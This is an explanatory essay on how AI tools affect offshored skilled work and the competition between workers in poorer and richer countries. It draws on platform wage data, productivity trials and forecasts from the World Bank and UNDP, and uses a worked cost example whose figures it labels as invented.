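# Remote work, AI and competition between skilled workers in poorer and richer countries

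## Skilled work sold across borders: routes, pay gaps and the cost of distance

Offshoring means having work done in another country, either by an outside supplier or by the company's own staff there. Manufacturers did it first. Once internet connections became cheap, companies began to offshore services that can be delivered online, such as software, bookkeeping, design and customer support. A programmer in India or a call-centre agent in the Philippines can now work for an American client without emigrating. They earn much less than an American would for similar work, which is the main reason the client hires them, but often more than a local employer would pay them.

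AI software that drafts text, writes code or translates can make workers abroad more productive and easier for foreign clients to deal with. It can also do some of the work itself, which gives clients less reason to look for cheaper workers anywhere. Economists and development agencies disagree about which effect will be larger.

### Four routes

Skilled work crosses borders by four main routes, which differ mostly in who finds, checks and manages the worker.

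A freelance platform is a website, such as Upwork, where clients hire people from anywhere by the task or by the hour. A web developer in Lahore, for example, fills in a profile, posts an hourly rate in dollars and applies for jobs that clients advertise. The site handles the billing, keeps a fee and shows her ratings to future clients. Nobody knows how many people work like this. *Working Without Borders*, a World Bank study by the youth employment programme S4YE, put the number of online gig workers at between 154 million and 435 million, including people who label images for pennies as well as skilled freelancers. A large share of them live in India, Bangladesh and Pakistan, according to *Lessons from Online Gig Work in India and Indonesia* (2025), a background paper for the UN Development Programme.

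In direct remote employment, the foreign company hires the worker as a member of staff. An accountant in Nairobi might belong to the finance team of a London company, with a monthly salary and a manager she sees on video calls. Hiring someone in a country where the company has no office used to be legally difficult. Companies such as Deel and Remote.com now handle the regulatory side, as the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey notes in *Virtual migration* (2025).

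Business process outsourcing (BPO) firms do support, back-office or IT work for client companies, often from another country. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) includes a vignette about Perlah, who works in a call centre in the Philippines, where the industry employs about 1.3 million people. She opens accounts and sorts out card problems for customers of an American bank. An AI tool now listens to her calls and suggests replies. Some save her time, but she ignores others because they are wrong for the case. Many callers still prefer a human, but she worries about what will happen as voice-based AI improves.

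The last route is the captive centre, an office abroad that a multinational owns and staffs for its own work. In India it is called a global capability centre, or GCC. Frey gives average pay for a Google software engineer, an example of a worker on this route, as $6,000 a year in Manila and $128,000 in New York. The Manila figure is only $500 a month, which makes it doubtful that the two averages describe the same kind of engineer, though the gap is surely large.

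On each of these routes, someone has to handle the difficulties of working at a distance. On a platform, this is mostly the client, who has to choose a stranger using ratings and test scores and then check the work. An outsourcing firm recruits and supervises its own people and includes the expense in its fee. A multinational with a captive centre pays for the managers and the building itself, and gets more control in return.

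### What the same job pays in different countries

Comparisons of pay between countries usually mix different jobs, employers and qualifications. A freelance platform removes much of that problem, because people in Manila and Ohio apply for the same jobs and quote prices in the same currency. Brinatti, Cravino and colleagues (2023), in *The International Price of Remote Work*, used one of the largest such sites, which handled about $2 billion of work in 2020. They collected the public profiles of 100,023 workers from 183 countries in January 2019 and November 2020, keeping only people who had earned money on the site. Each profile gave an hourly asking price, occupation, test scores, ratings and past earnings. They also gathered job histories for 30,520 of these workers, and knew the employer's identity and location for 348,000 of the jobs. Asking prices were a decent guide to real pay, since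 workers received on average about 2% less than they asked.

Most of the work on the site is done by people in poorer countries for employers in richer ones. About 70% of the workers lived outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while 88% of the employers were inside it, and more than half of all employers were American. India supplied about 20% of the workers, the United States 17% and the Philippines 12%. In 87% of the jobs, worker and employer were in different countries. The median asking price was $18 an hour. The work is a serious source of income for many workers, and 42% said they were available for more than 30 hours a week.

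Indian workers earned, on average, about a third as much as American workers. The worker's country accounted for at least a quarter of the variation in hourly pay. In a November 2022 version of the paper, Brinatti and colleagues put the share at roughly a third, more than everything else they could observe about the worker, the job and the employer combined. Pay also rose with average income in the worker's country, with an elasticity of 0.22, so freelance pay is about 2% higher where GDP per head is 10% higher, and about 1.7 times as high in a country ten times as rich. Pay for ordinary, non-remote jobs differs more between countries, so the gap on the platform is what remains when workers from everywhere compete directly.

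The link between pay and national income held up when Brinatti and colleagues accounted for workers' observable characteristics, their occupations, their employers' locations and the fact that people in different countries work for different employers. These checks cover many of the differences between workers that might explain the link, though not all. The slope was nearly the same among American states, where freelancers in poorer states charge less than those in richer ones even though no border, foreign currency or visa separates them.

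Profiles still miss some differences in skill, but exchange rate changes offer a way to test whether these explain the pay gaps. If the Philippine peso loses 10% of its value against the dollar, a Filipino designer's ability does not change, but the local jobs she could take instead now pay less in dollars. If ability alone set her dollar price, it would stay the same. Brinatti and colleagues found that dollar pay falls by about 2% in such a case, so the worker's pay in local currency rises by about 8%. The elasticity behind this, 0.20, is close to the 0.22 they had measured across countries. They concluded that conditions in the worker's local labour market partly set the price of remote work. This assumes that currency swings do not themselves change how productive remote workers are, which seems reasonable over a year or two.

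In the model that Brinatti and colleagues propose, the pay gap persists for two reasons. Workers can choose between the local and the remote market, and someone in Lahore will accept a rate that someone in Chicago would refuse. Clients also treat workers from different places as imperfect substitutes, so a lower price wins over only some of them. If clients saw the workers as interchangeable, they would all hire the cheapest and pay would converge.

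When a worker's competitors changed their pay by 10%, the worker's own pay moved by about 7% in the same direction. To separate competition from shocks that hit everyone in a trade at once, Brinatti and colleagues used only the pay changes caused by inflation and exchange rates in the competitors' countries. Since most people on the platform live outside the United States, an American freelancer's rate depends partly on South Asian exchange rates.

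The study also shows that remote work does not automatically go abroad. All grant writers on the platform work remotely, yet fewer than a third of American grant-writing jobs went to someone outside the United States.

Researchers at the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, found a gap of similar size. Platform workers in developing countries earn 60% less than those in developed ones, even after controlling for basic characteristics and type of task, as The Star reported in *UN: Workers' rights under threat* (2021). Both sets of figures date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they don't measure how generative AI has since affected the market.

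### A rule for comparing costs

Pay that is two-thirds lower does not make the work two-thirds cheaper. A client with a worker abroad also pays a cost of distance, meaning whatever the client spends beyond the wage because the worker is far away: checking, misunderstandings, extra management and the risk of a bad hire. The worker may also finish less in an hour, perhaps because of weaker training or slower equipment, or because she knows less about the client's business. A simple rule puts these together:

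Cost per unit = (wage + cost of distance) / output per hour

One unit is the amount of work that a worker in the client's country finishes in an hour. The wage and the cost of distance are in dollars per hour worked. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Case | Wage | Cost of distance | Output per hour | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker at home | $60 | $0 | 1 | $60 |
| Worker abroad | $15 | $15 | 0.6 | $50 |
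| Abroad, output rises to 0.8 | $15 | $15 | 0.8 | $37.50 |
| Abroad, cost of distance falls to $9 | $15 | $9 | 0.6 | $40 |
| Home, output rises by a quarter | $60 | $0 | 1.25 | $48 |
| Abroad, output rises by a quarter | $15 | $15 | 0.75 | $40 |

In this example, the worker abroad earns a quarter of the home wage, but the client saves only $10 a unit, or about 17%. This labour-cost advantage would disappear if output abroad fell from 0.6 to 0.5, or if the cost of distance rose from $15 to $21. Such a small advantage would help explain why many jobs that could move abroad have stayed at home.

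AI can change how much a client saves by hiring abroad. It can raise output per hour, but this changes the saving only if one worker's output rises by a larger proportion than the other's. If an AI assistant makes both workers a quarter faster, the client still saves the same 17%. AI can also lower the cost of distance, for instance by cleaning up written English or making work easier to check. This helps only the foreign worker, because the home worker has no such cost.

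The other possibility is that AI agents, which carry out tasks from start to finish by themselves, compete with both workers. An agent earns no wage. If it delivers a unit for $55, including the cost of having someone check the result, it undercuts the worker at home, but the worker abroad still gets the job. Below $50 it undercuts both, and the difference between $15 and $60 an hour no longer matters for that piece of work.

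The rule assumes that the client gets the same quality either way, and it leaves out data-protection law and the value of having someone there in person. A harder problem is that platform data measure wages quite well but hardly measure output or the cost of distance. Most arguments about AI and offshoring are about those last two quantities, which nobody observes directly.

### The rival forecasts

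The trade economist Richard Baldwin gave the hopeful case one of its names, telemigration. In a 2019 column for The Financial Express, *Digital technology and telemigration*, he defined it as "people sitting in one nation and working in offices in another nation". In his example, an economics professor in Zurich earns about 20 times what one in Manila earns. Baldwin argued that if professors could teleport, the University of Zurich would surely hire a few from Manila, and that digital technology is moving the world in that direction. In terms of the cost rule, the wage gap is already very large and technology is reducing the cost of distance.

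Adam Ozimek, then chief economist at Upwork, re-examined the occupations that an earlier economist, Alan Blinder, had identified as easy to offshore, and found no widespread offshoring of American jobs. Companies had mostly hired more remote staff inside the United States and made more use of freelancers, according to Social Europe's *Globalisation, telemigrants and working conditions*. In *Telemigration and Development* (2021), Baldwin and Jonathan Dingel treated offshore work as trade in services, and estimated the number of telemigrants by dividing the value of that trade by the average wage. To estimate how many more there would be if barriers fell, they used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the obstacles between them. Existing flows and predicted growth were both modest, and they judged telemigration "unlikely to be transformative"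 for the development of most emerging economies. This tempers Baldwin's earlier enthusiasm, but modest changes can only have modest effects in a standard gravity model, so the method would not predict a sudden break in how companies hire if AI caused one.

Frey's essay of March 2025 makes the case again with AI at the centre. He notes that average earnings in India buy 17% of what average earnings in Germany buy, and those in Ethiopia 5%. The economist Lant Pritchett has estimated that if the 1.1 billion people who say they would migrate temporarily for work could do so, each would gain about $15,000 a year, or $16.5 trillion a year in all. Politics in rich countries rules out migration on that scale. Frey argues that "virtual migrants" can get some of the gain without crossing a border, which gives voters who oppose immigration less reason to object.

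Frey concedes that today's pay gaps reflect real differences in productivity between places, but he argues that generative AI narrows those differences because the least experienced workers gain most from it and because machine translation removes the language barrier. He compares this with Uber, where satellite navigation made taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets less valuable and let newcomers do the job. The number of driving jobs did not fall, but established drivers lost about 10% of their hourly earnings. For professionals in rich countries, the newcomers would be workers abroad. Frey has since told the German weekly *Die Zeit* that far more of this work will move to low-wage countries, according to osna.fm's *AI Drives Job Outflow to Low‑Wage Nations*.

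Frey's comparison with Uber depends on a condition he does not spell out, that AI raises the output of people who still do the job. Satellite navigation met this condition because it told drivers where to go but they still did the driving. His argument is weaker for any task that software can do without a person.

The World Bank usually appears on the hopeful side of this debate, mainly because of how it announced its 2026 report. Its press release, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), says that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided their governments quickly close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. Most of that promise comes from uses that have little to do with offshoring, such as advice for small shopkeepers and farmers, tutoring, and medical screening where doctors are scarce.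 The World Bank also sees some hope in trade, because AI lowers communication costs and good machine translation could make more services tradable and open a path to development through services.

The Bank is undecided about AI's effect on offshoring. It cites one study that found AI increased the offshoring of services to developing countries by making workers there more productive, another that found no measurable effect, and a third that found AI displacing outsourced work on online platforms. It also reports that jobs outsourced to developing countries on one major freelance platform fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. Its economists think it highly probable that AI will increase inequality between countries, mainly because rich countries are adopting it much faster. In their most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from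 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies, but only from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones.

In *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), the UN Development Programme (UNDP) argues that many poorer countries have been catching up with richer ones for half a century through technology and trade, and that AI may now undo part of that gain. Its January 2026 article, *The Next Great Divergence*, describes two gaps. The capability gap is the head start of countries that already have the electricity, broadband, skills and companies to use AI. The vulnerability gap is the tendency of the harm to fall on the people and places least prepared for it. In a presentation of the same work, Philip Schellekens (2025), UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, warns that automating routine office jobs, such as those in call centres, threatens "traditional development ladders". He singles out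 Viet Nam and the Philippines as economies that could lose jobs and lack the public money to soften the effects.

Schellekens expects AI to both help freelancers and compete with them. *The gig economy is reshaping work in Asia and the Pacific* reports some evidence of this competition from Aapti Institute researchers, who studied online gig work for the UNDP. They found that generative AI tends to replace simple, low-paid tasks and that clients now expect more skill from the start, which makes it harder for beginners to find work. This weakens Frey's expectation that the least experienced workers will gain most from AI, because they can gain only if someone still gives them a first job. The UNDP argues that spending on skills and shared regional computing power could still help poorer countries use AI to catch up.

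### Difference-in-differences and AI exposure

A fall of 39% in a year could come from AI, or from a weak economy, a change in the platform's fees or clients moving to another site. To isolate the effect of AI, economists mostly use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one. Suppose freelance writers earned $1,000 a month before ChatGPT and $850 after it, while freelancers in a trade that AI barely affects went from $1,000 to $950 (these figures are also invented). The writers lost $150, but $50 of that seems to come from something that affected both groups, so the estimated effect of AI is a loss of $100. This estimate is right only if both groups' earnings would have changed by the same amount without AI. Researchers usually check whether earnings in the two groups moved together in earlier years, which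 can support the assumption but cannot prove it. If writers who lose work retrain and move into the comparison trade, pay falls there too, and the estimate comes out too small. An effect that hit every trade on the platform equally would not show up at all.

Researchers usually sort occupations into affected and unaffected ones with an AI exposure score, which estimates how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. They break each occupation into tasks, using a catalogue such as O*NET, the American government's database of occupations. People or a language model then judge each task, in one widely used version by whether a language model would let a person do it equally well in less than half the time. The researchers combine these judgements into a score for the whole job. The World Bank compared six common measures and found that most correlations between them were above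 0.7. All six rely on judgement and fixed job descriptions, so they miss new tasks and the latest AI. A high score also doesn't show whether AI will help a worker or replace them. The Bank's economists take medium exposure as a sign that AI will assist and high exposure as a sign that it will automate. On that basis, generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. Exposure also doesn't measure use. Jobs in high-income countries are about three times as exposed as jobs in low-income countries, but internet users in high-income countries are 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT.

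## What AI adds to a worker's output, and who can use it

Researchers measure AI's effect on workers by giving an AI assistant to some people and not to others, then comparing how much each group gets done. The effect on offshoring depends on whether workers abroad gain more than workers at home.

### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the best-known study of this kind, followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American company that sells business software. About 89% of them worked outside the United States, which short summaries of the study seldom mention. These offshore agents were mostly in the Philippines and worked either for the company itself or for outsourcing firms. The customers were small American businesses, and a typical chat took about 40 minutes.

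Between autumn 2020 and early 2021, the company gave many of these agents an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It followed each chat, suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions. Because the company had few trainers and a fixed budget, people on the same team got the assistant in different months or not at all, which allowed a difference-in-differences comparison. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour, a rise of 0.30 on a base of about two, and customers were about as satisfied as before. Managers chose who went first and may have favoured their best people, but the estimate did not shrink when Brynjolfsson and colleagues used only the date each team began using it.

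Gains varied widely around the average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted agents into fifths by a mix of speed, success rate and customer ratings. The lowest fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour, while the top fifth showed no significant change and did slightly worse on quality. Agents in their first month on the job gained most, and those with more than a year gained nothing. After two months with the assistant, new agents did as well as colleagues who had worked without it for more than six months.

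The likely reason is that the AI company gave extra weight to chats handled by top performers when it trained the assistant, so the suggestions passed on what the best agents already did. The assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems. It saved less on common ones, such as password resets, which even beginners can handle, and on very rare ones, for which it had too few examples to learn from. Agents who had used the assistant for a few months also kept some of the gain during outages, finishing chats faster than they had before they got it, although outages were rare and the estimates are noisy.

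An experiment in China had similar results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that customer service agents at Alibaba, the e-commerce company, replied faster with an AI assistant and wrote a larger share of the messages, while customers had to type less.

### Writing and programming

An online writing experiment that Noy and Zhang published in 2023 gave similar results. People with an early version of ChatGPT finished professional writing tasks in about 40% less time, and the quality of their texts rose by 18%. The less skilled writers saved the most time, according to the summary in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026).

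Researchers have run more trials on programming than on any other skilled offshore trade. In one of the first, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork in 2022. Most of those who finished came from India and Pakistan. Their median income was between $10,000 and $19,000 a year, most had a degree, and they had been coding for six years on average. Each had to write a simple web server as fast as possible, for a fee that fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. A random half could use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while the programmer types.

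Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. The true reduction could be anywhere from 21% to 89%, because only 70 people finished. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. The task also suited an AI assistant about as well as any task could, because it was short, standard and complete once the code passed twelve automatic checks. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, notes that every later study of a broader group found a smaller gain.

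The largest of the later trials studied developers doing their ordinary work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments in which Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers. Across 4,867 people, those who used it completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 points, so the plausible range is roughly 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt it and gained more from it, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works.

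The 320 developers in the Accenture experiment worked in Southeast Asia, while Microsoft's were mainly in the United States, according to jaeminson's notes on the paper. Access to Copilot raised the number of code changes that developers submitted each week by 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture and by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). If workers in poorer countries gained most, the increase should have been larger at Accenture. I would not rely heavily on this comparison, since the two companies do different work and the Accenture group was small.

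### Being inexperienced and being abroad

Frey's case for "virtual migrants" depends on the inference that workers in poorer countries should gain most from AI, because less experienced workers gain most and workers in poorer countries have often had less training. The trials support the claim about less experienced workers but don't settle whether workers in poorer countries gain most.

The customer support study sorted agents into fifths by ranking them against others at the same employer, so a beginner and a veteran at the same Manila call centre would have been in different groups. Few of the agents were American. Even if all of them had ranked in the top fifth, close to half of that fifth would still have worked abroad. The 36% gain for weak agents and the zero gain for strong ones therefore come from agents who mostly lived in the same country. The 15% average gain is mainly for Filipino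 workers, and is weak evidence of how much their American colleagues gained.

People who sell skilled work across borders are also rarely beginners. The freelancers in the Copilot trial had six years of experience and mostly held degrees. AI usually helps less experienced workers more, so a new graduate in Ohio would gain more from it than a programmer like that in Lahore.

The same trial comes closest to a direct test. Peng and colleagues checked whether programmers who earned less than $20,000 a year gained more from Copilot than those who earned more, and found that the gains differed by less than a minute. But the margin of error was nearly an hour in either direction, so the trial could have missed a sizeable difference.

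Better support for Frey comes from an experiment outside any company. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) point out that employers hire people of similar ability, so studies inside firms miss the larger gaps in the wider population. They gave 1,174 adults with very different levels of schooling the same business problem and let some of them use an AI assistant. Without it, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher, a moderate gap. With it, the gap was about three-quarters smaller, at 0.139, and both groups did better than without AI. So AI can narrow differences that come from schooling as well as from time in a job. The task didn't need specialist knowledge, though, which clients who hire abroad are usually paying for.

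Whether AI narrows the gap between countries probably depends on why workers in poorer countries produce less. An AI assistant can explain a British tax form to a bookkeeper in Nairobi who has never seen one, but it can't do much if she loses two hours a day to power cuts or if nobody has told her how the client's business works.

### Relative gains in the cost example

In the invented example from the cost rule, the worker at home costs $60 a unit. The worker abroad costs $50 a unit, because the $15 wage and $15 cost of distance add up to $30 an hour, and the worker produces 0.6 units an hour. The table shows how these unit costs change when only output per hour changes.

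| Gain abroad | Gain at home | Cost per unit abroad | Cost per unit at home | Client's saving from hiring abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $50 | $60 | 17% |
| 15% | 15% | $43 | $52 | 17% |
| 35% | 5% | $37 | $57 | 35% |
| 5% | 35% | $48 | $44 | None; abroad costs 7% more |

Equal gains again leave the client's saving unchanged. If the foreign worker gains 35% and the home worker 5%, the saving doubles. These figures are close to the gains of the weakest and strongest support agents, so the third row roughly shows the saving when the foreign worker is a beginner and the home worker is an expert.

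The last row swaps the gains, which makes the worker at home cheaper despite earning four times as much. In this example, the saving from hiring abroad disappears once AI's multiplier on output at home is 1.2 times its multiplier abroad, for instance with gains of 38% at home and 15% abroad. All four rows hold the wage abroad at $15, but workers there who produce more may be able to charge more, or clients may press them to charge less.

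### Newer tools and expert users

Most of these trials tested AI assistants that finish a line of code or answer a question. *Agentic Delegation* noted in May 2026 that research on productivity had hardly covered AI agents, which can take a bug report and deliver the fix. A worker using an agent describes the work and judges the result instead of producing it, and experts might plausibly be better at that.

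The trials by METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, follow experts over time. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers had chosen from their own open-source projects (*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, 2026). Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers knew their code very well, and the projects were large and mature, so AI could add little to what they knew.

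METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many programmers had switched to AI agents. Ten people from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI than without it, and 47 new recruits took about 4% less. Neither result is statistically significant, and METR thinks both probably understate the gain. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others.

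So experts who lost time with the tools of early 2025 were probably saving time by the end of that year. But this doesn't show that experts now gain more than beginners. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review from November, found five studies in which junior programmers benefited more. For senior programmers, the results ranged from smaller gains to no effect to a decline, and one study found gains only among experienced programmers. Harder tasks generally brought smaller gains, and people who already knew the tools mostly did better.

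Agents may also hide a lack of skill for a while. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 59 computer science students at two American colleges wrote a program with either an agent or a chatbot and then had to extend it. The students with agents got more done, and differences in their background skill showed less in the results. But they understood their code less well, which made it harder to build on. A client might never notice this problem in a one-off freelance job, but a company that has its software maintained abroad for ten years would.

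If the newest tools turn out to favour experts, the 35% and 5% in the table are no longer a reasonable guess, and equal gains or the last row become more likely. But richer and poorer countries both have experts and novices. A senior engineer in Bengaluru would gain along with one in Boston, and her labour-cost advantage would not change. Juniors in both places would lose out. That matters more for poorer countries if their exported work is more junior, which is plausible for call centres and basic coding but much less so for captive centres that do research or design.

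### Connection, price and training

Workers need an internet connection to use AI. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler 2026), published by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank, estimates how many workers in jobs exposed to AI are online. It treats exposed jobs with lower exposure scores, such as those of managers and shop assistants, as jobs that AI could help, and those with the highest scores, mainly clerical ones, as jobs that AI could automate. The estimates come from household surveys, and from a statistical model where surveys had no data.

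Jobs that AI could automate make up under 3% of employment in low-income countries, but most of the people who hold them are already online. Among college graduates in those countries, 13.2% have such a job, and 72% of those who do are online. Jobs that AI could help are spread much more evenly around the world, but in poorer countries lack of internet access is an obstacle to using AI in them. Shop assistants make up 6.7% of workers in Poland and 5.1% in Guinea-Bissau. Nearly all of the Polish ones have internet access, compared with 4.3% of those in Guinea-Bissau. In Mali, only 12% of jobs are exposed to AI, and a tenth of the people in them are online. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that AI may disrupt developing countries before it benefits them.

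In the 49 countries with usable data, about 15% of the jobs that AI could help (66.9 million of 441.8 million) are held by workers without internet at home. The real gap is probably larger, because the data leave out China and there are no good surveys for many of the poorest countries. Workers with internet at home may also lack a computer. Counting computers as well, López-Calva, Rodríguez-Castelán and Winkler (2025) estimate in *Artificial intelligence is transforming middle-class jobs. Can it also help the poor?* that 17 million jobs in Latin America could benefit from AI but lack the basic digital tools. In Mexico, the richest fifth of workers are 5.6 times as likely as the poorest fifth to have a job that AI could help and that uses a computer.

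Selling design work to a client in Berlin requires an internet connection, so people already in the offshoring market have one. Poor connections mostly limit who can join later, for example graduates in smaller African towns. They do not protect the clerks and call-centre agents already in the market, whose jobs AI could automate.

Price is a smaller obstacle than it first appears, at least for simple tools. A chatbot subscription at $20 a month costs about as much as an hour's work at $18, the median asking price on the freelance platform that Brinatti and colleagues studied. The burden is greater for someone on an ordinary local salary. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gives average white-collar pay as $7,778 a month in the United States and $1,740 in India, so $20 would be 0.3% of the American salary and 1.1% of the Indian one. The true Indian share is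 higher, because the salary figures are adjusted for India's lower prices and the subscription is charged in dollars. Upwork programmers who had just used Copilot gave the highest monthly price at which they would want to hear about its release. Their average answer was $27, which is between 1.7% and 3.3% of the group's median income.

Heavy use of AI agents could shrink the client's saving from hiring abroad. Suppose that an agent costs $1,000 a month for each worker, or $6.25 an hour, and raises output by 15% both abroad and at home. In the example, a unit would then cost about $53 abroad and $58 at home, so the client's saving would fall from 17% to 9%. Because the tool costs the same everywhere, the difference in wages matters less as the tool makes up more of the total cost. Price can also limit access. The company in the customer support study capped the number of support workers who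 got the assistant because the technology was expensive at the time.

Training depends heavily on how someone sells their work. The support agents got a three-hour online session from their employer's supplier, and that was enough to produce the 15%. An outsourcing firm or a captive centre can organise this for thousands of people at once, but freelancers have to work it out alone. Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 71 freelance knowledge workers and interviewed 20 for *Upskilling with Generative AI*. Many used AI to plan what to learn, but they found its advice generic and had to spend time checking it. They were wary of asking other freelancers, who compete for the same contracts. They also struggled to show clients what they had learned, because learning from a chatbot gave them no certificate or reference.

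Practice seems to matter more as the tools get more powerful. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes two days when engineers at a company tried coding agents. Their inexperience with agents was a major reason for the disappointing results. By the second day, the code written with agents was closer in quality and readability to code written without AI, though it still worked less well. If proficiency takes weeks of paid practice, employees will gain it sooner than freelancers, and employees of rich companies soonest.

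### How many workers this concerns

*The Jagged Global Economy* compares 141 countries by how much of their current work AI could speed up or change. Murugan and colleagues averaged the ILO's exposure scores for the occupations in each country, weighting each occupation by its share of the workforce. Luxembourg, with its many bankers, scores highest at 0.37, and Burundi, where most people farm, scores lowest at 0.14.

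Countries that score 0.10 higher on the exposure index use Anthropic's chatbot Claude about twelve times as much per working-age person. But the index mostly reflects how many people work in offices. Once Murugan and colleagues accounted for national income and the share of people in white-collar jobs, it added almost nothing to the prediction of Claude use.

It also treats an occupation as the same job everywhere. Gmyrek and colleagues tested that assumption with skills surveys from 46 countries and found that workers in poorer ones do less analytical work and use computers less, even when they have the same job title. Many of those surveys date from 2012 to 2016, so part of the gap may have closed. The gap is also probably smaller for offshore workers, since an accountant in Nairobi who closes the books for a London company does much the same tasks as a colleague in London.

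Skilled services employ few people in most poorer countries. Finance, IT and professional services employ 13% to 20% of workers in high-income countries, 6% to 10% in upper-middle-income countries and 0% to 4% in poorer ones, according to the World Bank's *Will Generative AI make good jobs harder to find?* Even in India and the Philippines, which are known for exporting these services, the share is no more than 3%. Murugan and colleagues put white-collar work at 14% of Indian employment, but that figure includes every manager, teacher and clerk, most of whom serve local people.

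These jobs pay well by local standards, so they account for a larger share of wages than of employment. White-collar workers in India earn 30% of all wages. But if skilled services produced a tenth of a country's output and AI made every worker in them 15% more productive, the one-time gain in national output would be 1.5%. For a much larger gain, many more people would have to enter this kind of work, and most of them would first need a foreign client willing to hire them.

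## Getting hired from abroad: language and job applications

A programmer in Lahore who could do a job well still has to persuade a client in Ohio to hire her. He can't watch her work first, so he judges her by her application, where capable people abroad often look worse than they are. Her English may be awkward even though her code is good. He has probably never heard of her university and can't easily check her degree. If she is new to the platform, she has no ratings from earlier clients and can't get any until someone hires her.

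Clients have many applicants to choose from. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) reports that small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a platform much like Upwork, attracted 29 applications on average in 2021 and 2022, and that clients seriously considered about 12 of them. Clients' doubts about applicants are part of what makes it hard to get hired from abroad. AI can reduce these doubts by correcting a worker's English, but it can also add to them, because a client learns less from a good application when everyone can produce one.

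### Written English

Cao and Li, at the National University of Singapore, studied whether ChatGPT helped Upwork freelancers whose first language is not English, in a working paper described in *Levelling the playing field* (Wong, 2025). They used difference-in-differences to compare non-native with native speakers over the 11 months before and the 11 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Native speakers were the comparison group, on the assumption that ChatGPT adds little to the English of people who are already fluent.

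The market as a whole was shrinking, but non-native speakers had 1.5% fewer job losses than native speakers, and their earnings per job fell by 4% less. Their total earnings improved by 5.5% relative to those of native speakers. They also won contracts with bigger budgets and longer completion times. Fluent non-native speakers formed more connections with clients in high-income countries such as the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. This is a little odd if ChatGPT helps by correcting poor English, since fluent speakers need the least correction. Perhaps clients in richer countries care about even small improvements in English.

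Cao and Li then ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in November 2021, with data from January 2021 to October 2022. A sound comparison should show no effect, but they found smaller effects that were still statistically significant.

| Non-native speakers' gain relative to native speakers | Around ChatGPT's release | Placebo, one year earlier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
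| Number of jobs | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.2 points |
| Earnings per job | 4% | 2.2% | 1.8 points |
| Total earnings | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.3 points |

Non-native speakers were therefore probably catching up before ChatGPT existed. Wong takes the larger figures after its release as confirmation that ChatGPT sped this up. Cao and Li are more careful and say their main results may overstate its effect. If the earlier trend had continued, ChatGPT would account for almost none of the gain in jobs and less than half of the gain in earnings, as the last column shows. This estimate is crude, because nobody knows whether the trend would have continued at the same pace.

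The comparison with native speakers may also overstate the benefit to non-native speakers. Native speakers may well do more of the English writing and editing on Upwork, which ChatGPT can also do. If so, some of the relative gain for non-native speakers comes from native speakers losing writing jobs. Either way, a gain of two or three per cent in earnings is small when Indian freelancers earn about a third as much as American ones.

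### Accents and live translation

Call-centre agents, unlike freelancers writing to clients, can't correct their words before the customer hears them. Teleperformance, a French company that runs more call centres than any other, uses software that softens its Indian agents' accents during calls. In a newspaper report quoted in Language Log's *A new voice morphing application*, the company's deputy chief executive, Thomas Mackenbrock, says that the software works without delay, makes customers more satisfied and shortens calls.

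The company gives no measurements there, and it has a financial interest in the software because, according to TechSpot, it invested $13 million in Sanas, the start-up that makes it. Omind, which sells similar software, advertises calls up to 59 seconds shorter and sales per hour 26% to 49% higher in *AI Accent Conversion for Call Centers*, but gives no supporting evidence. Yet Omind's *AI Accent Conversion for Call Centers Improving Live Customer Conversations* advises managers to compare similar calls before and after switching the software on, and not to quote a percentage improvement until they have evidence from their own use. Nobody seems to have published an independent trial of accent software, or of software that translates calls live.

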